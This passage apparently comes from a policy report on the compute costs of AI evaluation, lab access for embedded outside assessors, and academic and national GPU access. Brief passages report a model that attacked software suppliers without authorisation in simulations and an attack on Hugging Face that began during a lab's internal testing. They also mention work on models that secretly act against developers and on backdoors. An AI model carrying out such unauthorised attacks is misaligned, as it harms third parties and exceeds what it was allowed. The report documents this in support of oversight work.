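Evaluators can also avoid expensive set-ups that perform no better than cheaper ones. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks. Another, using GPT-5, completed 42 per cent for $171. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5 per cent, while another scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686. Kapoor and colleagues also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases.

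The two groups tested different things, which may explain why that last finding seems to conflict with AISI's. AISI used cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI notes that extra computing during a test can make a large difference on such tasks because success is easy to check. An agent can keep trying until an attack works. When an agent can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, more tokens may only give it more chances to make mistakes. Evaluators can use a cheap set-up for ordinary comparisons, but they have to pay for long runs to find the most a model can do in a field like hacking.

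### What government institutes spend

It is unclear how much government institutes spend on computing for evaluations, but AISI can evidently test leading models on a large scale. In September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. EvalEval reports that AISI has run agents for millions of steps to study the effect of larger budgets.

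But government budgets have limits too. EvalEval includes AI safety institutes among the groups that now reach financial limits before technical ones, although it gives no budget for any of them. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a set of test runs once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The saving from such a tool can be large. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the number of runs needed for a standard error *s* is

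*n = p(1 − p) / s²*.

Estimating an agent's success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 runs if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 19 if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. An evaluator who planned 100 runs for each agent could therefore skip 81 of them for the second. Cutting runs this way helps much less when the evaluator is looking for rare behaviour, which requires many runs even when nearly all of them look the same.

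### When more money doesn't help

In July 2026, evaluators told Axios about short testing periods and capped API access. These limits can stop a test even when the evaluator has the money to run it.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs come to about 280 million tokens per model. If a tester can use 200,000 tokens a minute through an API, running the tests once takes 23 hours and running them eight times takes nearly eight days. A tester with only four days can't finish eight runs, even with unlimited funds. Kapoor and colleagues built software that cuts the time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of tests in parallel, but it works that fast only if the lab accepts that many requests at once.

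Lawrence Chan blames these problems on labs being free to decide what access evaluators get. The Hugging Face investigation supports that view, since companies can evidently provide the access for a thorough assessment when they want one. OpenAI wanted METR to study the incident quickly and gave it unusually high usage limits. Earlier in the year, several companies had also let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

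A compute shortage may still make labs less willing to raise evaluators' limits, even though the evaluators never see a higher price. At a margin of 80 per cent, giving away $400,000 worth of tokens costs a lab about $80,000 in computing. If paying customers are waiting for the same GPUs, the lab also loses sales, which raises the cost to as much as $400,000.

Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a lab uses a new model internally. The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own testing, so a test of the final version would have come too late to prevent it.

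### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

| Assessor and lab | Size or length | What the lab provides | Limits on publication |
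|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Tools and compute | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Compute, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

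OpenAI pays for the computing in at least two of these projects. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its staff or work, but OpenAI covers its compute costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo the compute it needs for independent testing. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR accepts free API credits from labs, so Anthropic probably covers much of its computing there too.

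Assessors who use a lab's offices, machines and compute don't need to rent GPUs at market prices, but they depend on the lab. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These assessors can meet the financial part of that standard, but it's harder to see how they meet the operational part.

The need for future access can also influence an assessor more than money does. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while they wrote, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Even if METR had paid the $400,000 itself, it would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts and faced the same pressure.

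In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues more broadly that METR has too few staff, that it has no authority Anthropic can't withdraw, and that its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties and shares a research centre with some lab staff. These objections don't depend on who pays for compute, and a larger compute budget wouldn't resolve them.

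The terms of access have changed over time. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of part of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not do so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from Anthropic's internal report alone and made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. They expected different terms for later work.

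OpenAI's assessors have negotiated some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can still withhold the evidence, but these rules let readers judge how much the restrictions affected the result.

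OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

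A charity or government could pay for the assessors' tokens, which would make them less dependent on AI companies. But under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI would still approve the staff, decide on requests for further access and block publication of results about models it uses only internally.

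## How much compute do academics have, and does having little hold back their work?

Academic AI projects typically use about four GPUs. Papers that used more GPUs get somewhat more citations, but in a 2022 survey most researchers considered skilled people more important than compute. Nearly all of this evidence predates the 2026 price rise, and it reveals little about projects that academics never started because they lacked GPUs.

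### Four GPUs at a time

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world how much compute one person or project could use (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). About 60 per cent of the respondents were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips. The survey spread by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups, so researchers unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to answer.

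In this survey, 85 per cent of respondents had no cloud budget. Most relied on their institution's machines, which varied enormously. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, consumer cards that cost about $1,300 each. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before deadlines. Forty-one per cent had clusters that could not run a single job across several machines, which rules out any model too large for one machine.

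In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024 and selected 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used enormous clusters. Most of the papers came from universities, but the figures also include company papers.

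Only about 17 per cent of the papers gave a number of GPUs, so the median is based on a minority of them. Hao and colleagues therefore also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the author's answer with the published figure for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46 per cent of these cases, and fewer in 15 per cent. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs had run experiments left out of the paper.

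The largest of these studies, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,921 papers on language technology from three conferences between 2020 and 2025. It calculates each paper's "GPU capability" by taking the largest set-up the paper reported and multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's theoretical top speed. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations a second, equivalent to four A100s at about 310 trillion each.

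That was nearly 14 times the median for 2020, or growth of about 1.7 times a year. Researchers had moved to newer chips, and more of them used between three and eight GPUs at once. Patel estimates that the frontier labs' compute grows threefold a year. His figure covers a company's whole stock of chips, while the academic one covers a single set-up, but the gap between academics and labs was probably widening well before GPU rents rose.

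### What four GPUs can do

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on academic hardware, by timing a few training steps and scaling up. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. With ordinary settings, four A100s would need 41 days. The best combination they tried of methods that speed up training or save memory, such as splitting the model's data between GPUs, would cut that to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

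A careful academic can therefore repeat the training of a small model, but larger models soon become impractical. Training the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights would take about 170 days on four A100s, which is longer than the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted (123 days).

Four GPUs are enough for much of the interpretability research described earlier. A paper that takes 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours would occupy them for less than two weeks. Four A100s also have enough memory to hold a model with 70 billion weights, but not one with a trillion, no matter how long the researcher can wait.

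### Do papers with more GPUs have more influence?

Chen and colleagues found that GPUs were much more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 per cent of papers with the most GPU capability had 84 to 90 per cent of total GPU capability, 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the conference awards.

If citations were unrelated to GPUs, that fifth of papers would have received about 20 per cent of all citations. It received 27 to 32 per cent, so its average paper had about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations as the average paper outside it. This advantage is sizeable but far smaller than the advantage in hardware.

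Part of the advantage could arise because some popular topics need many GPUs. Chen and colleagues therefore compared papers on the same topic from the same year and conference, and adjusted for team size and the number of organisations involved. The table shows the difference associated with ten times as much GPU capability.

| Outcome | Difference with ten times the GPU capability |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
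| Citation rank in a different comparison group | 1.3 points higher, but possibly zero |
| Expected number of citations | 61% higher |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Chance of winning an award | 0.9 percentage points higher, but possibly zero |

A paper that would otherwise rank at the 50th percentile would move to between the 53rd and 54th. GPU capability explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in rank. The expected number of citations rises much more, because a few papers attract a huge number of citations, and those papers affect an average far more than they affect a ranking. Someone who hopes to write one of those few papers may gain more from extra GPUs than the change in rank suggests.

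The GPUs may not have caused the extra citations, because researchers at famous institutions tend to have both more hardware and more readers. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier records, the difference in rank fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points among papers with enough data, but they could not measure everything that makes a team successful.

Chen and colleagues' measure of compute includes the speed of the GPUs but not how long they ran, so four A100s count the same whether a researcher used them for an afternoon or for six months. Errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is, so the study may understate a real effect. Chen and colleagues also had to leave out papers that reported no GPUs, which may include papers by researchers who bought all their computing as tokens.

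Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly related to total computing speed. They also compared accepted papers with 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences. The rejected and withdrawn papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that the number of GPUs would be a poor predictor of whether a paper was accepted.

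### Projects that never become papers

A study of published papers can't count research that nobody carried out. Suppose a department has 100 good ideas, 60 that need four GPUs each and 40 that need 64 each. If its researchers can't get more than four GPUs, they can publish 60 papers, and those papers may do very well. A comparison of citations would then make the department look successful but leave out the 40 projects it couldn't run.

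*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States on how often a lack of compute had changed their plans over the previous two years. Seventy-six per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. Researchers short of compute seem to have made many of their projects smaller or simpler instead of giving them up.

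Even these figures may understate the effect. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Such a researcher may never reject a project for lack of compute, because compute has already shaped which projects they consider. Another respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors couldn't afford to run more.

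One good project can serve an academic's career as well as another, but it may not answer the same safety question. For example, an excellent, widely cited paper on a small model may still leave open whether a particular large model has a hidden flaw. Citation counts are therefore a better guide to whether academics can succeed with few GPUs than to whether they can answer the most important safety questions.

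### Compute or skilled people?

Gelles and colleagues also asked researchers how important different resources were to the success of their most significant project. Of the respondents, 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data.

If their project's budget doubled, about half of the researchers said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy more or better compute. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute.

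Academics and company researchers reported using about the same number of GPU-hours for their most demanding project, although academics spent less money and may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried than company researchers that a lack of compute would limit their future work.

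The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, together less than 2 per cent of the list. People who answered may differ from those who didn't, and researchers who had already left the field because they couldn't get GPUs were unlikely to be on the list.

The problem is much more serious for heavy users of compute than the average suggests. In the survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, researchers who already used a lot of compute worried most about not having enough, and the heaviest users in universities worried more than any other group. Heavy users also chose compute more often as their top spending priority. CSET warns that a programme offering everyone more compute could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users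 may be the quickest to apply.

That group has probably grown since 2022. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2 per cent of papers accepted at the eight conferences in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2024. Gelles and colleagues ran their survey months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer academics worked on large language models. Many of the later papers needed only a few GPUs, but a survey now would include many more people who can barely run the models they study.

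Even if academic research is held back more by a shortage of skilled people than by a lack of compute, AI companies' revenues can still harm it, because a lab that earns more can pay more for researchers as well as for chips. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that labs are drawing professors and students away from universities. If talent is the scarcer resource, losing a doctoral student to a lab may damage a project more than a 40 per cent rise in its GPU bill. Most academics in the CSET survey did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry, so giving universities more GPUs would probably not stop people from leaving.

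### Safety research and the 2026 price rise

These studies rarely separate safety research from the rest of AI. Hao and colleagues come closest, with categories for security and for explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability. Security papers used somewhat fewer GPUs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hao and colleagues placed 86 per cent of all papers under language processing, a category that may include many papers on language model safety. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of respondents used GPUs to analyse models, but not all of that work concerns safety.

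The studies' dates are a bigger problem for measuring the effect of higher prices. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose mainly between December 2025 and March 2026, and the studies mostly cover earlier years. Gelles and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2022, and Khandelwal and colleagues did so in April 2024. Hao and colleagues studied papers published up to 2024. Chen and colleagues included papers from 2025 but measured citations only for papers up to 2023, because newer papers have had less time to collect them.

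No published study appears to compare academics' compute before and after that rise. In November 2026 Allen and Taufer were still calling for surveys and interviews to find out how access to computing and money affects who can do research.

Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. When rents rise 38 per cent, as one-year contracts did, a fixed budget buys 28 per cent fewer GPU-hours. If a research group cut its GPUs by the same share, and if GPUs really do cause higher citation ranks, its papers would fall by

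*3.52 × log₁₀(1.38) = 0.49 percentile points*.

A doubling of rents would lower them by about one point. Hardly anyone would notice either change.

But some projects can become impossible even when the average effect is small. A group that goes from 16 H100s to 12 loses only a quarter of its hardware, but it needs 13 to hold a trillion-weight model. The group would have to compress the model or give up running it.

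A future study would also have to separate the effect of GPU prices from that of tighter research funding, since a researcher who lost access to GPUs in 2026 may have lost a grant, faced a higher bill, or both. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. In a survey of American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year but hardly changed at the 25th percentile, so poorer departments had little extra money to meet the higher prices of 2026.

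### Why owning GPUs delays a price rise

Most academics use machines that a university has already paid for. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of academics used computers at their own institutions, and 46 per cent used nothing else. Higher prices therefore affect these researchers gradually.

Suppose a university owns 1,000 GPUs and has a fixed budget that is enough to replace a fifth of them each year. If GPU prices rise 40 per cent and stay there, it can buy only 143 GPUs a year instead of 200, so its cluster shrinks by 57 GPUs a year. A university that rents 1,000 GPUs on a fixed budget would lose 286 as soon as its rent rose 40 per cent.

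| Years after a 40% price rise | GPUs owned | GPUs rented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 714 |
| 1 | 943 | 714 |
| 3 | 829 | 714 |
| 5 | 714 | 714 |

If prices returned to their old level after two years, the first university would have lost only 11 per cent of its GPUs. But owning machines does not protect a university that needs to expand, because all the additional GPUs cost the new price. Ownership also delays the benefit of falling prices or faster chips.

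Harvard may soon expand in this way. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university is considering spending about $25 million on GPUs, though the amount is not final. The new cluster would be about the size of the existing one at Harvard's AI research centre, the Kempner Institute, which has 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s.

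Renting 1,100 H100s for a year at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour would cost

*1,100 × 8,760 × $2.35 = $22.6 million*.

The purchase would therefore cost about as much as 13 months of rent, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. At the October 2025 rental price of $1.70 an hour, it would have equaled 18 months of rent. Rising rents make buying more attractive, as long as machine prices don't rise as fast.

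Harvard may struggle to buy 1,100 top-end GPUs for $25 million, or about $22,700 each. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four H100s at $130,000, or $32,500 per GPU, and server makers have raised their prices since. At the 2024 price, $25 million would buy about 770 H100s. The Kempner cluster also contains other kinds of GPU, so the university could reach 1,100 with a cheaper mix.

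For smaller purchases, Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from AWS for five years cost about $650,000. Averaged over every hour of those five years, buying cost at most about 57 cents per GPU-hour and renting about $1.86. The rent covers electricity and maintenance, which an owner pays for separately.

An owner also pays for hours when nobody uses the machine. If a GPU costs *C*, lasts *T* hours, costs *k* an hour to run and is busy for a share *u* of the time, then each useful hour costs

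*(C / T + k) / u*.

With *C* at $25,000, *T* at 43,800 hours (five years) and assumed running costs of 30 cents an hour, each hour of use costs $1.09 if the GPU is busy 80 per cent of the time and $2.90 if it is busy 30 per cent. AWS charged $1.48 an hour for an A100 before October 2026. At that price, buying would be cheaper if the GPU were busy more than about 59 per cent of the time. A campus cluster with a queue several days long easily exceeds that level of use, but a research group that needs GPUs for one month a year does not.

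Universities mostly allocate time on their clusters by priority. Harvard's Kempner Institute serves its own affiliates first and normally limits each user to 16 GPUs at once. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs at Harvard was "essentially infinite". Researchers at UW-Madison can use hundreds of GPUs for free, but their jobs wait in a queue and can run only for a limited time. If higher rental prices push researchers off the commercial cloud and onto clusters like these, the queues will grow even though the clusters stay free.

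A limit of 16 GPUs is generous by academic standards. Sixteen H200s can run Kimi K3, so a Kempner researcher could study a leading open-weight model that someone with four GPUs can't load. Kempner can offer this because Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave it $500 million. According to a Yale University report that The Harvard Crimson cites, $150 million of the gift is for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries.

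### Can grants pay for cloud computing and tokens?

University accounting rules used to give researchers another reason to buy their own GPUs. Universities usually add a percentage to a grant project's expenses, called indirect costs, to pay for buildings and administration. American federal rules exempted equipment from this charge but not cloud services. The University of Washington's *UW waives indirect cost on cloud services* (2015) explains that a $100,000 cluster cost a grant $100,000, while $100,000 of cloud computing cost it $157,000, even though the university had to house, power and cool the cluster but only had to pay an invoice for the cloud.

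At the same rate, an H100-hour that Lambda sells for $3.99 would cost a grant $6.26. This 57 per cent charge is larger than most of the price increases of 2026, so a university that still adds it could cancel out the recent rise for its researchers by dropping it.

The University of Washington stopped charging indirect costs on cloud computing in 2015. UNC's *Change in F&A Recovery on Cloud Computing Costs* (2022) announced that the university would do the same from January 2023, partly because several funders had restricted the practice. UC San Diego's *Indirect Cost Exemption* describes a similar policy and acknowledges that researchers may once have had a financial incentive to buy more equipment than they needed. These changes made renting compute more attractive a few years before rental prices began to rise.

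Universities generally let researchers spend grant money on cloud services if the funder allows it. UW-Madison's *Using Research Grant Funding for Cloud Services*, for example, permits it subject to federal rules on costs. The more common obstacle may be that the grant has no budget line for these services, since someone who applied for a grant in 2023 could not have known how many tokens an agent would use in 2026.

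Rules on tokens can be stricter. In *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models*, Zumbach and McGuire (July 2025) told University of Iowa researchers not to use two classes of grant funds to buy tokens in bulk or subscribe to AI services. The university treats both as paying in advance, which the rules for those funds forbid. They recommended that researchers pay for tokens as they use them.

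Under the Iowa rule, researchers can still use grants to buy tokens, but they can't get a bulk discount, which Zumbach and McGuire acknowledge could save money, or buy next year's tokens at this year's price. If a university applied the same reasoning to GPU rentals, its researchers could also lose access to the cheapest contracts, since sellers often want a quarter of the money in advance.

Subscriptions don't always protect a university from price changes either. Yam News's *大學租賃AI恐陷長期財務風險* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved its business customers from a flat subscription to a basic fee plus token charges, which sharply raised costs for universities that had budgeted for the flat fee. The article argues that universities should run open-weight models on their own hardware. That would suit routine tasks such as answering students' questions but would not help a researcher testing Claude.

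Some universities control token spending with a hard limit. The University of Pittsburgh's *Approving Pitt AI Connect Funding* describes a service that lets researchers use GPT, Claude and Gemini and charge the cost to a grant. The service cuts off any project that reaches its monthly budget. This prevents surprise bills, but an evaluator whose agents use more tokens than expected could lose access partway through a test.

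Some Chinese universities give away tokens. The University of Science and Technology of China was the first to offer every student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026). That many tokens would cost $800 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 input. The cost is probably far lower if the university runs open-weight models on its own GPUs. A full day's allowance would cost $12 to $35 per person on Ornn's estimate for such models. The allowance would cover a great deal of ordinary evaluation work.

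## Who gets time on national research computers?

National research computers mostly serve university researchers whose projects a review panel has approved. These users pay nothing, so a rise in GPU rental prices doesn't take away hours they have already won. But they compete with a growing number of other applicants, who in Britain now include government-backed start-ups. Neither the American nor the British programme appears to have published how much of its computing goes to AI safety.

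### From application to queue

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers shared access to public machines, along with computing and services that companies contribute. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process. Researchers write a proposal of about three pages that calculates the hours they need, and at least two people review it in rounds held about once a month. A committee with members from every computing centre then matches approved projects to machines, and may change the number of hours. Successful applicants hear within three months, wait another one to three weeks for their accounts, and must use their computing time within a year.

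Researchers who can't yet estimate how much computing time they need can apply to NAIRR for a smaller start-up allocation on a single machine. The allocation lasts up to three months, and review takes at most two weeks.

An allocation only lets a researcher join the queue. On most shared machines, a program called a scheduler gives each waiting job a score and starts the one with the highest score that fits on the free hardware. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how Britain shares out research computing, write the score roughly as

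*priority = a × waiting time + b × fair share + c × project tier + d × job size + …*

The fair-share term is higher for people who have used the machine little in recent weeks. Administrators choose the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Suppose they give one point for each day of waiting and up to ten points for fair share. If a group that hasn't used the machine lately gets all ten and a heavy user gets two, the heavy user's job must have waited eight days longer than the group's to tie.

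The scheduler also fits small jobs into gaps, as long as they don't delay bigger ones. This helps the typical academic with a four-GPU job more than someone who needs 32 GPUs at once to hold a very large model. Users must state a time limit for each job, and the scheduler ends any job that exceeds it, so most people ask for more time than they need. That makes their jobs harder to fit into those gaps.

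Zachariadis and colleagues tested several sets of rules on a simulated crowded machine. Jobs waited 113 minutes on average when they ran in order of arrival, and 81 minutes when their size also affected the order. The researchers then replayed real jobs from 2022 and 2023 on Anvil, a machine at Purdue University. The rules made almost no difference there because Anvil was only about a quarter full. Priority rules crowd out lower-priority jobs only when a machine is busy, and the Anvil data are too old to show how busy American GPUs are now.

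Queues work better for unattended training runs than for interactive interpretability research, because an interactive session blocks other users from its GPUs even when it isn't using them.

Outside evaluators get even less from these machines. An evaluator who has a few days with an unreleased model can't wait three months for an allocation, and the lab wouldn't let the model run on a public machine anyway. NAIRR also requires its users to publish their results openly, which would be difficult if the test were confidential.

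Higher GPU rental prices don't reduce the hours in a project's allocation, but they can lengthen the queue, as they can on campus clusters. They also give everyone more reason to request as many hours as possible.

### The American programme since 2024

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. CSET estimated that the first six public computing sites had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5 per cent of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The other sites together had the speed of about 625 H100s.

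NAIRR's projects also shared these machines with other scientists. By mid-2024, the allocations that CSET could match to a machine totaled 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the six sites could have completed in ten days at full speed.

The pilot has since gained newer chips. Dahan and colleagues' list of public machines for January 2026 includes 1,360 H100s and similar Nvidia chips, spread over five machines, and about 900 older A100s. NAIRR still shares some of these with ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating computer time. By comparison, Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has 808 H100s and H200s, and Britain's largest public machine has 5,448 chips of the same generation.

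The closest thing to a refusal rate comes from *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a talk by NSF's head of research computing (Antypas, 2025). The pilot received more than 600 requests in its first 15 months, and 350 approved projects were under way. If every other request had been refused, the refusal rate would have been about 42 per cent. The true rate was probably lower, since some requests must still have been under review. Even 42 per cent is well below the refusal rate for NSF's research grants, which reached about four-fifths in 2025. An American safety researcher is probably more likely to get GPU time than the money to hire someone to use it.

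By September 2026 the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. That month the agency awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the centre's work as running a national web portal, training and supporting users, and coordinating the organisations that supply the machines.

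The centre's award comes to $7 million a year and is mainly for services, not GPUs. Even if the centre spent all of it on one-year rentals at the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would get only 340 H100s. The amount of computing NAIRR has to share will therefore depend on other programmes. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, but some of that money will go on data and training. The award that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027.

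Between 2014 and 2023, the universities that do the most research, known as R1 universities, had about 71 per cent of the national machines' users and three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. This is partly because they have more researchers. But they also have staff who help with applications, and local GPUs on which researchers can test a program before applying. NAIRR's reviewers look for evidence of such tests. NAIRR's awards have at least gone to projects in all 50 states.

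### How much of NAIRR goes to safety research?

MeriTalk reports that NAIRR's first call, issued by NSF and the Department of Energy in early 2024, invited projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI." The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety and deepfake detection among the winning projects' main subjects. But the projects varied widely. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions language model safety alongside aquatic science and agricultural pests.

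By January 2026 the programme had six research focus areas. One combined AI methods for scientific discovery with methods that "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other five covered subjects such as automated laboratories, sensitive data and open-source tools. Safety researchers can still apply in the top category, and Dahan and colleagues give testing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. But safety researchers now compete with projects from a much wider range of science.

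Some safety work has received time. Antypas presented four projects as highlights in 2025, and one of them, at the University of Washington, studied how to remove back doors from models. Another tested whether compressed language models remain accurate and robust. An official picked these four for a talk, so they don't show how common safety work is among the several hundred other projects. NAIRR lists its projects and their allocations on its website, so someone could count the ones on safety, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

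NAIRR also supports safety research indirectly through NDIF, where one allocation can help many interpretability researchers who don't appear on NAIRR's list. A count of project titles would therefore miss some safety work.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of British supercomputers for AI. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. The University of Cambridge ran a smaller machine called Dawn until replacing it with Zenith in October 2026.

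The table shows the awards described in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The last column gives the number of GPUs that would use up each award if they ran continuously.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them | GPUs running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers and companies | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9.1 |
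| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |

A full Gateway award gives a researcher about as many GPUs as academics typically have already, though they are faster than the ones most academics use. Renting the same amount of GPU time would cost about $40,000 at Lambda's on-demand H100 price of $3.99 an hour. The award would cover at least eight interpretability papers like the one on transcoders, which took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours.

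The largest models use up 10,000 hours quickly. If a GH200 could hold no more of a model than an H100, the award would cover running a trillion-weight model on 16 GPUs for 26 days, or Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs for 13 days. A researcher who wanted to run Kimi K3 for longer would need an award the size of an Innovator grant.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs Gateway with the government's business and science department. Staff give each application a light review and put it in one of three tiers, as UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* explains. Every two weeks they award the available hours to the top tier first, with priority for people who haven't used AIRR before. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in a tier, they choose partly at random. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, and the rest have to apply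 again.

Choosing among good proposals by lottery is faster than full peer review, and it doesn't favour famous laboratories. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that an allocation review takes 60 to 100 hours of staff time. DiRAC, a British service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round, and its reviewers judge the science and the computing separately. Rounds like this take months.

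The government published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultants London Economics in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities accounted for 414 projects, and that the machines had enough capacity for all users during the period studied. The evaluation adds that demand is now "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", particularly because of new allocations to start-ups.

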